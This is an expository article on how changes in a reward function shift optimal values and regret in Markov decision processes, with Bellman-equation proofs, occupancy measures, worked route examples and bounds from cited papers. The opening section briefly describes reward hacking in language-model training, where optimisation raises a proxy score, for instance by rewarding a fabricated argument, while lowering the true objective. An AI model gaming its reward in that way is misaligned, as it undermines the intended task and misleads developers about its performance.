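# How much a change in the reward function can change an optimal policy's value, and how distances between reward functions are defined

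## Reward functions, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning any program that acts step by step, learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function gives the numerical reward for each action in each situation. Designers use this function to state the task. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For most tasks outside games, nobody can write down such a clear score, so the agent optimises a function that resembles the intended one but does not match it. The theory of reward differences covers how much the best achievable total can change when the reward function changes, how much an agent loses by pursuing the wrong reward, and how to define a distance between reward functions that predicts this loss.

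### Why the two rewards differ

The true reward, R, is the function by which the designers would judge behaviour, and the proxy reward, R̂, is the function that the agent optimises. Designers either write R̂ by hand or fit it to data. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that reward learning has become popular because rewards for many tasks are so hard to write by hand. In reward learning, an algorithm infers the reward from people's choices between samples of behaviour, or from expert demonstrations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that the right data can be hard to collect and interpret, and that a learned reward that is accurate on its training data can still mislead an agent that optimises it, because optimisation leads the agent to behaviour unlike that in the data. The paper argues that in practice it is often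 better to treat a reward function as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

Large language models are trained on several kinds of proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model (stated in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), in which a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₀ with probability σ(R(a₁) − R(a₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and about 88 per cent when the reward for a₁ is higher by 2. Other training schemes replace the person with an AI judge or an automatic check such as a unit test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that all of these schemes reduce a complex aim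 to one score. For instance, a check of the final answer can give a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof. They attribute reward hacking, in which training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, to this gap between the aim and the score.

Errors in a reward function can be oddly specific. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for good answers in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but two thirds of those mentions. The developers later removed what OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* calls the "goblin-affine reward signal".

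A more systematic error comes from confusing means with ends. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a common fitting method that ignores the second possibility because it treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward only. Suppose people also weigh what a situation will lead to. If they compare single steps, and the comparisons link all the situations, then with unlimited data the method recovers each situation's long-run prospects, up to a constant, instead of its reward.

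### The decision process and a running example

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts are

- a set of states S and a set of actions A, both finite here;
- a transition function P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward function R(s,a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more.

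"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Some works let the reward also depend on the next state, written R(s,a,s′). Averaging over s′ reduces this to R(s,a) without changing any expected total reward.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards from the start:

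J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps whose rewards noticeably affect the return. No policy can earn a return greater than the largest single reward times 1/(1−γ).

In a small example, an agent starts in one state, picks route A, B or C, and stays on it forever. The MDP has four states: the start, with three actions, and one state for each route, where the only action is to continue. Every step, including the first choice, gives the chosen route's fixed reward, and γ = 0.9.

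| Route | True reward per step | True return | Proxy reward per step | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | 0.9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each proxy reward is within 0.1 of the true reward, yet A and B have the same value under the proxy and differ in value by 2 under the true reward.

### Optimal values and the Bellman equation

The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward that policy π collects from state s onwards. Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The optimal values V* and Q* are the highest that any policy can achieve. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, restates the classical result that in a finite discounted MDP a single deterministic policy attains V*(s) at every state.

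Optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over where the action might lead. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions available in s. In the example, choosing A at the start gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and choosing B gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.

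The right-hand side of the equation defines the Bellman operator T, which turns any guess Q into a new guess TQ. Q* is the guess that T leaves unchanged. The natural way to measure how far a guess is from Q* is with the sup-norm ‖f‖∞, the largest absolute value that a function f takes. For example, the sup-norm of the list (3, −4, 1) is 4. The sup-norm of the difference between two value functions is the largest difference between them at any single point.

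Measured this way, T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor:

‖TQ − TQ′‖∞ ≤ γ‖Q − Q′‖∞

Applying T to two functions adds the same reward to both, so the reward cancels when the results are subtracted. The maxima of two functions can differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions, and averaging over next states cannot widen that gap. The remaining difference is multiplied by γ, so the largest gap after applying T is at most γ times the gap before. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T therefore has exactly one fixed point, Q*, and applying T repeatedly from any starting guess converges to Q*, with the error after k rounds at most γᵏ times the original.

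If all estimates start at zero, those for the start state in the example are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, with errors of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. According to Rawat, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The reward is only an added term in T, so a change in the reward shifts T's output by exactly that change. The bound on how far optimal values can move starts from this fact.

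### Occupancy measures

A second description of the same problem separates what the agent does from what it earns. The occupancy measure of a policy records the discounted number of times that the policy visits each state and action:

η^π(s,a) = Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

An agent that takes route A has weight 1 on the choice at the start and weight 9 on carrying on along A. The weights total 10, and in general they total 1/(1−γ). Some works, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) among them, multiply by 1−γ so that the total is 1. Return is the sum of each weight times its reward, the inner product of two lists of numbers:

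J(π) = Σ_s,a η^π(s,a) R(s,a) = η^π · R

Only some lists of weights are attainable. The weight on a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the weight that flows into it from any state, including itself. For the state on route A, this gives 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). These flow equations are linear, and together with the requirement that no weight be negative they define a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and randomised policies give the remaining points. Any point of the polytope can also be turned back into a policy, in which the probability of taking an action in a state is the weight on that action divided by the total weight on the state. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that any policy that draws on the past has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current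 state, so allowing memory does not enlarge the set.

In the running example the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. An agent that picks A with probability p and B with probability q earns 10p + 8q.

Finding an optimal policy thus means maximising a linear function over a polytope, and at least one corner is always optimal. Replacing R by R̂ changes only the direction in which the function increases, not the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain proxy optimisation. In the triangle, the true reward increases towards corner A, while the proxy is constant along the edge from A to B.

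Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the reward's direction has a drastic effect on the optimal policy. An agent moves among three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent reaches the goal through the intermediate state and then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on. It can stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes. Policies are judged by average reward per step, without discounting, and the best one passes through the intermediate state to the goal. Now suppose a proxy reward differs from the true one only by giving M/20 in the intermediate state. If M is large and the waits are long enough, the proxy-optimal policy stays in that state forever and earns a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. Since no policy can visit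 the goal often, the triangle of attainable visit frequencies is very flat, and a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to move the optimum to another corner. The proxy's error is M/20 + 1, which is small relative to M but large in absolute terms whenever M is large.

### Regret, and what it is easy to confuse with it

Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following one policy when a better one is available. The regret of a policy π relative to the true optimum π* is J(π*) − J(π), with both returns computed under R. Normalised regret divides this by the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can achieve, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, that gap is 10, so an agent on route B, which has regret 2, has normalised regret 0.2.

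People tend to confuse three quantities when they discuss a changed reward function. The change in optimal value is the difference between the best return under R and the best return under R̂, each measured by its own reward function. Regret compares the returns of two policies, both measured by R. The change in policy is a difference in behaviour, and measuring it doesn't require rewards. In the running example, the optimal value at the start falls from 10 to 9, a change of 1. An agent that is optimal under the proxy R̂ may take A, with no regret and no change of policy, or B, with a regret of 2 and a completely different path. B's return is 9 under R̂ and 8 under R.

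Other proxies for the same true reward pull the quantities further apart:

| Proxy reward on A, B, C | Change in optimal value at the start | Proxy-optimal route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1 | A or B | 0 to 2 |
| 2, 1.6, 0 | 10 | A | 0 |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | 0 | C | 10 |

Doubling every reward doubles the optimal value but causes no regret. Swapping the rewards of A and C causes the largest possible regret, even though the optimal value at the start stays the same. Comparing V* at every state would reveal the swap, because the value of being on route A drops from 10 to 0. The change in optimal value and the regret therefore need separate bounds. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, give a theorem for each, using costs to minimise instead of rewards. One bounds the shift in optimal value when the costs change,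 and the other bounds the loss of a policy that acts on inaccurate values.

Policies are the least stable of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that optimal values vary continuously with the reward, while the optimal policy can jump. If two actions tie for best in some state, raising the Q-value of one by a small ε makes it strictly better. The Bellman equation then gives the reward that would produce the new Q-values, which differs from the original reward by at most ε(1+γ) anywhere. An arbitrarily small change in the reward can therefore force an agent that had been choosing the other action to switch. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness in the policy removes such jumps but makes behaviour less decisive.

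If the tie is in the true reward, a jump moves the agent between two equally good actions, so it loses nothing at the moment of switching. In the running example, the tie is in the proxy. If every proxy reward differs from the true one by less than 0.1, A stays the only optimal route and regret is zero. At 0.1, A and B tie under the proxy, and any further error in B's favour raises regret to 2.

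## How far the optimal value moves when the reward changes

If no single reward changes by more than ε, then no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1−γ), which is ε times the effective horizon. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same MDP, with optimal action values Q₁* and Q₂*, the bound is

‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖∞ ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ / (1−γ)

The optimal value is Lipschitz continuous in the reward with constant 1/(1−γ), meaning that it changes by at most 1/(1−γ) times the change in the reward. Xu describes this as a standard result in dynamic programming. It has a short proof from the Bellman equation and another from occupancy measures.

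### The proof from the Bellman equation

Q₁* and Q₂* each satisfy a Bellman equation with their own reward and the same transitions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q₁*(s,a) − Q₂*(s,a) = R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [max_a′ Q₁*(s′,a′) − max_a′ Q₂*(s′,a′)]

The next step uses the inequality that makes the Bellman operator a contraction, |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|. At the point where f is largest, f exceeds g by at most max |f − g|, and g is at most max g, so max f exceeds max g by at most max |f − g|. Swapping f and g shows that max g exceeds max f by at most the same amount.

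Write D for ‖Q₁* − Q₂*‖∞. By the inequality, each square bracket is at most D in size. Their average over next states is also at most D, because the probabilities sum to 1. So for every state and action,

|Q₁*(s,a) − Q₂*(s,a)| ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ + γD

The right-hand side is the same for all states and actions, so it also bounds the largest value of the left-hand side, which is D itself:

D ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞ + γD

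Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives the bound. It also holds for V*, since V* is the maximum of Q* over actions and the same inequality for maxima applies. Csáji and Monostori instead prove the bound for V* first and then extend it to Q*.

### The proof from fixed policies

A fixed policy visits the same states and actions whatever the reward function is. Its return therefore changes by

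J₁(π) − J₂(π) = η^π · (R₁ − R₂)

The weights in η^π are nonnegative and sum to 1/(1−γ), and each entry of R₁ − R₂ has absolute value at most ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞. So replacing R₁ with R₂ changes any policy's return by at most ‖R₁ − R₂‖∞/(1−γ). The optimal return is the maximum over policies, so the inequality for maxima, applied to policies instead of actions, gives it the same bound. Starting the agent from a chosen state and first action gives this bound for every entry of Q*.

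This route also shows which reward errors matter. Let π₁ be optimal for R₁ and π₂ optimal for R₂. Under R₂, π₁ earns at most J₂*, and under R₁, π₂ earns at most J₁*. These two facts trap the change in optimal return:

η^π₂ · (R₁ − R₂) ≤ J₁* − J₂* ≤ η^π₁ · (R₁ − R₂)

Only errors on states and actions that π₁ or π₂ visits can change the optimal return. In the running example, suppose the reward on route C rises from 0 to 0.5 per step. The general bound allows a change of 5, but the optimal return from the start stays at 10 because route A is still best. The change of 5 does occur in the value of already being on route C, which rises from 0 to 5.

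### Tightness and growth with the horizon

In the running example, the proxy reward differs from the true one by at most 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so the bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The optimal value at the start falls from 10 to 9, so the change equals the bound. This happens in any MDP when every reward shifts by the same amount c, because every value then shifts by c/(1−γ). The bound would therefore fail with any constant smaller than 1/(1−γ).

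| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Largest change in optimal value for a reward change of 0.1 | Reward change that keeps the bound at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 |

The bound on the change in optimal value grows as γ approaches 1, but the largest possible return grows at the same rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that return is 1/(1−γ), so a reward error of 0.1 moves the optimal value by at most a tenth of the maximum at any discount factor. A long horizon does harm when a small error recurs at every step and the true reward comes only once. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.01 at every step adds up to 10, which is enough to outweigh a single true reward of 5.

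The sup-norm bound is the same everywhere, even in parts of the MDP where the two rewards agree. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper bound for each state and action separately. When the transitions are the same, their bound on |Q₁*(s,a) − Q₂*(s,a)| is the solution d of

d(s,a) = |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ d(s′,a′)

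This is the Bellman optimality equation with the size of the reward error in place of the reward. d(s,a) is the largest discounted total error that any policy could accumulate, starting with action a in state s. In the running example, d is 1 for A and B and 0 for C, where the proxy is correct.

Lecarpentier and colleagues use the bound for an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The value in a new task cannot exceed the known value from an old task plus d. RMax, the exploration algorithm they build on, assumes the maximum value of 1/(1−γ) for anything unfamiliar. When the limit from the old task is smaller, using it instead keeps the agent from exploring options that cannot be good.

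### The slope of the optimal value

For small changes in the reward, one can compute the change in optimal value exactly instead of bounding it. Since some corner of the occupancy polytope is always optimal, and there are finitely many corners, the optimal return is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the reward:

J*(R) = max_π η^π · R, with π ranging over deterministic policies

A maximum of linear functions is convex and piecewise linear. Its graph consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and the slope can only increase across a kink. In the running example, if route A's reward per step stays at 1 and route B's is b, the optimal return is 10 when b is below 1 and 10b otherwise.

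*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves the piecewise linearity, and also that the optimal value never falls when a reward rises. It credits Jacob Stavrianos with a proof that the optimal value is sublinear. This implies that the optimal value for the sum of two reward functions is at most the sum of their separate optimal values. The bound holds because a single policy has to serve both rewards at once. A corollary in the paper mistakenly calls the function concave, but sublinear functions are convex.

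Where the optimal policy is unique, its linear function lies strictly above the others and stays on top for any small enough change in the reward. The derivative of the optimal return is then the coefficient of the reward in that function:

∂J*/∂R(s,a) = η^π*(s,a)

A small change in a reward changes the optimal return in proportion to how often the optimal policy collects that reward. At the true reward in the running example, the derivative is 1 for choosing A at the start, 9 for carrying on along A, and 0 for everything else. Raising the reward for carrying on along A by 0.01 therefore raises the optimal return by 0.09. At the proxy reward, A and B tie, so the optimal return has a kink. Raising B's reward per step raises the optimal return by ten times as much, while lowering it has no effect.

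These derivatives sum to 1/(1−γ), the Lipschitz constant. Changing all rewards by the same amount therefore attains the bound, whatever the original reward function.

Linear programming leads to the same derivative. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the search for V* as a linear programme: find the values v with the smallest average over starting states such that

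v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ R(s,a) for every state and action

In the linear programme for the optimal value, each reward is the limit in one constraint. Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem whose solution gives the rate at which the optimum changes as each limit changes. Here that solution is the occupancy measure, so it gives the rate at which the optimal value changes with each reward.

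In practice a reward function often has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, show that if the reward is differentiable in θ with bounded derivatives, Q* is Lipschitz continuous in θ. Except on a set of parameters of measure zero, its derivative φ satisfies

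φ(s,a) = ∂R(s,a)/∂θ + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) φ(s′,a′)

where π is a policy that picks the best action according to Q*. This is the ordinary equation for the value of a fixed policy, with the reward's derivative in place of the reward. Nobody has to work out how the policy would respond, because to first order the response does not affect the optimal value. Neu and Szepesvári use the derivative to adjust a reward function until the behaviour it produces matches an expert's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains the second and third derivatives as well, for a regularised version of the optimal value that has no kinks and a reward that is linear in its parameters.

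Because the optimal value is convex in the reward, errors that cancel out on average in the reward do not cancel out in the optimal value. Suppose that the proxy rewards for routes A and B each have an independent error of 0.3 per step, equally likely to be upwards or downwards. The proxy reward for A is then 1.3 or 0.7, and for B 1.1 or 0.5. The higher of the two is 1.3 in half of the cases, 1.1 in a quarter and 0.7 in a quarter, an average of 1.1. The optimal proxy return therefore averages 11, although the true optimum is 10. The average is too high because maximisation tends to select a route whose proxy reward is too high.

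### Changes in the transition probabilities

An agent may also have a wrong model of where its actions lead. Let ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where this sum is largest. Csáji and Monostori prove that

‖V₁* − V₂*‖∞ ≤ γ ‖R‖∞ ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ / (1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice in this bound. A reward error changes the return by at most its own size at each step, but a transition error can put the agent in a state where the whole remaining return is different, and that return can be as large as ‖R‖∞/(1−γ). The rest of the proof follows the Bellman argument, and the second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the same rearrangement at the end. Unlike an earlier bound of this kind, this one does not grow with the number of states.

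The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, covers both kinds of error for a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in the following form for rewards between 0 and 1, where ε_R bounds the reward error and ε_T the transition error:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

Since this holds for every policy, it also holds for the optimal values, by the same step from policies to maxima as before.

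Lobel and Parr show that the transition term is far too pessimistic for long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T of probability at every step, and over many steps this comes to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains. Adding up the resulting losses gives

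|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2))

A pair of two-state MDPs attains this bound. In the true MDP, the first state gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself, and the second state gives a reward of 0 forever. In the model, the first state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R, and the agent moves from it to the second state with probability ε_T/2 at each step.

The table compares the three bounds when the rewards are correct and the transition error is 0.01.

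| γ | Largest possible value | Csáji and Monostori | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999, the two older bounds exceed the largest value any policy could have, so they are uninformative. The tight bound is still very large, and a loss of that size can occur. For example, a 0.005 chance per step of falling into a worthless state cuts the value from 1,000 to 167.

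When only the reward has errors (ε_T = 0), the simulation lemma and the tighter bound both reduce to ε_R/(1−γ), the bound from the start of this section.

### Changes in the discount factor

The discount factor is a design choice, and changing it also changes the optimal value. For two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and the same reward, Csáji and Monostori prove that

‖V₁* − V₂*‖∞ ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| ‖R‖∞ / ((1−γ₁)(1−γ₂))

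On route A, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises the value from 10 to 100, a change of 90, which is exactly the bound. The value is Lipschitz in the rewards and transitions, but not in the discount factor. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step has value 1 at γ = 0, and its value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even though γ changes by less than 1. The value is Lipschitz in γ if γ is capped at a fixed number below 1.

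A change of discount factor is equivalent, as far as optimal values go, to a particular change of reward. Csáji and Monostori show that the reward

R(s,a) + (γ₂ − γ₁) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V₂*(s′)

with discount factor γ₁ has the same optimal values as R with discount factor γ₂. For route A, this reward is 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 10 per step, and at γ = 0.9 it adds up to 100, as it should. Transition changes cannot stand in for reward changes in this way. If all rewards are zero, the optimal value is zero under any transitions, and only a new reward can alter it.

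Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, take derivatives with respect to the discount factor and not the reward. They leave the reward bound as it was, but improve the discount bound to

‖V₁* − V₂*‖∞ ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| min(‖V₁*‖∞, ‖V₂*‖∞) / (1 − max(γ₁, γ₂))

The new bound uses the smaller of the two optimal values in place of the largest reward. On route A it again gives 90, but it is tighter when high rewards are rare. For example, an agent that earns 1 on its first step and nothing afterwards has a value of 1 at every discount factor. If the discount factor moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the older bound allows this value to change by 90, and the new one allows 9. Feinberg and He also bound the change in the spread between the best and worst states, and this bound is tighter when different states and actions lead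 to similar next states.

The optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward but piecewise rational in the discount factor γ. Feinberg and He restate the known result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals. Within each interval, the set of optimal policies stays the same and every optimal value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.

### Average reward

Some problems have no natural discount factor, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. The fixed-policy argument still applies, because changing each reward by at most ε changes any policy's average by at most ε. The best average therefore also changes by at most ε, with no horizon factor.

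A horizon-like quantity comes back when the transitions change as well. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, consider MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Let ρ* be the best average reward in one such MDP and ρ*′ the best in another, with rewards that differ by at most Δ_r and transitions that differ by at most Δ_p. Then

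ρ*′ − ρ* ≤ Δ_r + Λ′Δ_p

Here Λ′ is the bias span of the optimal policy in the second MDP. The bias of a state is how much starting there adds to or subtracts from an agent's total reward, and the span is the difference between the largest and smallest biases. Bounding the absolute difference |ρ*′ − ρ*| requires the larger of the two MDPs' spans.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter, which is the expected number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the diameter is 20, a transition error of 0.01 changes the best average reward by at most 0.2. The agent can recover from any misplaced step within about 20 steps, so one such step cannot reduce the total reward by much more than 20. In the worst case for the simulation lemma, the agent never recovers, so the lemma's bound uses the effective horizon instead of the diameter.

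### Why a small change in optimal value does not make a proxy safe

These bounds limit the change in optimal value, whereas someone who optimises a proxy needs a limit on regret. Let π* be optimal for R and π̂ optimal for R̂. The regret of π̂ splits into two parts:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The first bracket is the change in optimal value. The second is how much higher the selected policy's value is under the proxy than under the true reward. If the agent in the running example takes route B, the brackets are 10 − 9 and 9 − 8, which sum to the regret of 2. With the proxy from the first section that swaps the rewards of A and C, they are 10 − 10 and 10 − 0, so the whole regret of 10 is in the second bracket. A developer who sees a trained agent's proxy return reach the expected level has evidence about the first bracket only.

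Even when two reward functions give the same optimal value at every state, a policy that is optimal for one can do badly under the other. Take a single state with two actions, where the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the proxy reward is the reverse. At γ = 0.9, V* is 10 under both reward functions, but the proxy-optimal agent receives no true reward. Comparing Q* instead of V* would reveal the difference, because the two actions' values are swapped. The example requires rewards that differ between actions. For rewards that depend only on the state, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that different reward functions always have different optimal value functions.

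A large change in optimal value also doesn't reliably show that two reward functions rank policies differently, because potential shaping can change V* by any amount without changing the ranking.

If R̂ itself is within ε of R at every state and action, each bracket is at most ε/(1−γ), the first by the bound on optimal values and the second by the bound for fixed policies. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ), twice the largest possible change in optimal value. Route B in the running example reaches this limit.

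## The loss from optimising the wrong reward

The two-bracket argument shows that regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ), where ε = ‖R − R̂‖∞, but it uses the bound on optimal values. Splitting the regret into three brackets requires only the simpler bound for fixed policies, and it also works for agents that do not fully optimise the proxy.

### The three-term split

Let π* be optimal for R and π̂ optimal for R̂. Adding and subtracting the proxy returns of both policies gives

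J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The two outer brackets each compare a single policy's returns under the two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket compares the two policies under the proxy. It is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Therefore

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

Route B in the running example attains this bound. The three brackets are 10 − 9, 9 − 9 and 9 − 8, which gives a loss of 2 out of a possible 10. The constant in the bound cannot be smaller, because the proxy in this example understates the best route by ε at every step and overstates the chosen route by the same amount.

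The proof uses only the fact that π̂'s proxy return is at least that of π*. Any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return, even one made by a single training update, can therefore reduce the true return by at most 2ε/(1−γ).

The bound does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Low regret in one environment is weaker evidence that a learned reward will work in others. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose learned reward ranks the best option correctly but puts the others in the wrong order. With proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8 for A, B and C, an agent takes A and has no regret. If route A closes, it takes C instead of B and loses 8. This loss is within the bound, which is 16 for an ε of 0.8.

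### The longer route through Q-values

Another way to bound regret is to bound the error in the value function. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, studied greedy policies, which take the action with the highest estimated value in each state. They proved that if an estimate Q̂ is within δ of Q* everywhere, its greedy policy loses at most 2δ/(1−γ).

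Suppose that a is the best action in some state s, and the greedy policy picks b. Then Q̂(s,b) ≥ Q̂(s,a). Each estimate is off by at most δ, so Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) ≤ 2δ. This is the cost of choosing b once and acting optimally afterwards. The performance difference lemma adds up such costs over the states that the policy visits:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ_s,a η^π̂(s,a) [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The result follows because the weights sum to 1/(1−γ) and each bracket with a positive weight is at most 2δ. The University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) sets this proof as an exercise. Singh and Yee argue instead from the state where the loss is largest.

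An agent that is optimal for R̂ is greedy for Q̂*, the optimal values under the proxy, and the value bound gives δ ≤ ε/(1−γ). Combining the two results gives a regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ)². For the running example this is 20, twice the largest possible loss. For an agent that plans with state values off by δ and rewards off by ε, Singh and Yee's bound is (2γδ + 2ε)/(1−γ), which also equals 2ε/(1−γ)² when δ = ε/(1−γ).

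δ is already a sum of reward errors over the whole horizon, so multiplying it by the horizon again adds an extra factor. That factor allows for a new mistake of size 2δ at every step. In the running example, δ is 1 and choosing B at the start is a mistake of size 2. Route B offers no further choices, so the agent makes this mistake once rather than ten times.

Arbitrary errors in Q can cause such repeated mistakes. For example, if a single state has two actions, a and b, with true rewards of 2 and 0, then at γ = 0.9, Q* is 20 for a and 18 for b. An estimate of 19 for both is within 1 of the truth, but the agent may then choose b forever and lose 20. By the Bellman equation, the reward function with these optimal values gives both actions 19 − 0.9 × 19 = 1.9. This is wrong by 1.9 for b, so a reward error of 0.1 cannot produce these estimates.

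The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) derive both bounds, 2ε/(1−γ) and 2ε/(1−γ)², for costs instead of rewards. They apply the Bellman operators of the true and approximate models to the same value function and measure how far the outputs differ. If the transitions are wrong, this difference depends on the value function, and measuring it at V* instead of at the approximate model's optimal value function multiplies the bound by 1/(1−γ). If only the reward is wrong, the outputs differ by at most ε for every value function, so the tighter bound always applies.

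### Errors that cancel

Write η* and η̂ for the occupancy measures of π* and π̂. Since return is the inner product of occupancy and reward,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = (η* − η̂) · (R − R̂) − [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R̂(π*)]

The bracket is never negative, so regret is at most (η* − η̂) · (R − R̂). Errors in the proxy affect this bound only where the two policies' visits differ. If the proxy also overstates route C by 0.5, the bound 2ε/(1−γ) rises to 10, but the occupancy bound for an agent on route B stays at 2 because neither policy visits C.

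Both occupancy measures have a total weight of 1/(1−γ), so the entries of η* − η̂ sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every reward error therefore changes nothing. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, define the span of a function, written here as sp, as its largest value minus its smallest. Subtracting from R − R̂ the midpoint between its largest and smallest entries leaves errors of size at most sp(R − R̂)/2. Putting these in place of ε gives

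J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ sp(R − R̂)/(1−γ)

The span is at most 2ε, and equals it only if the largest overstatement and the largest understatement are the same size, as in the running example. Adding 1 to every proxy reward in that example raises ε to 1.1 and the original bound to 22, but leaves the span at 0.2 and the span bound at 2.

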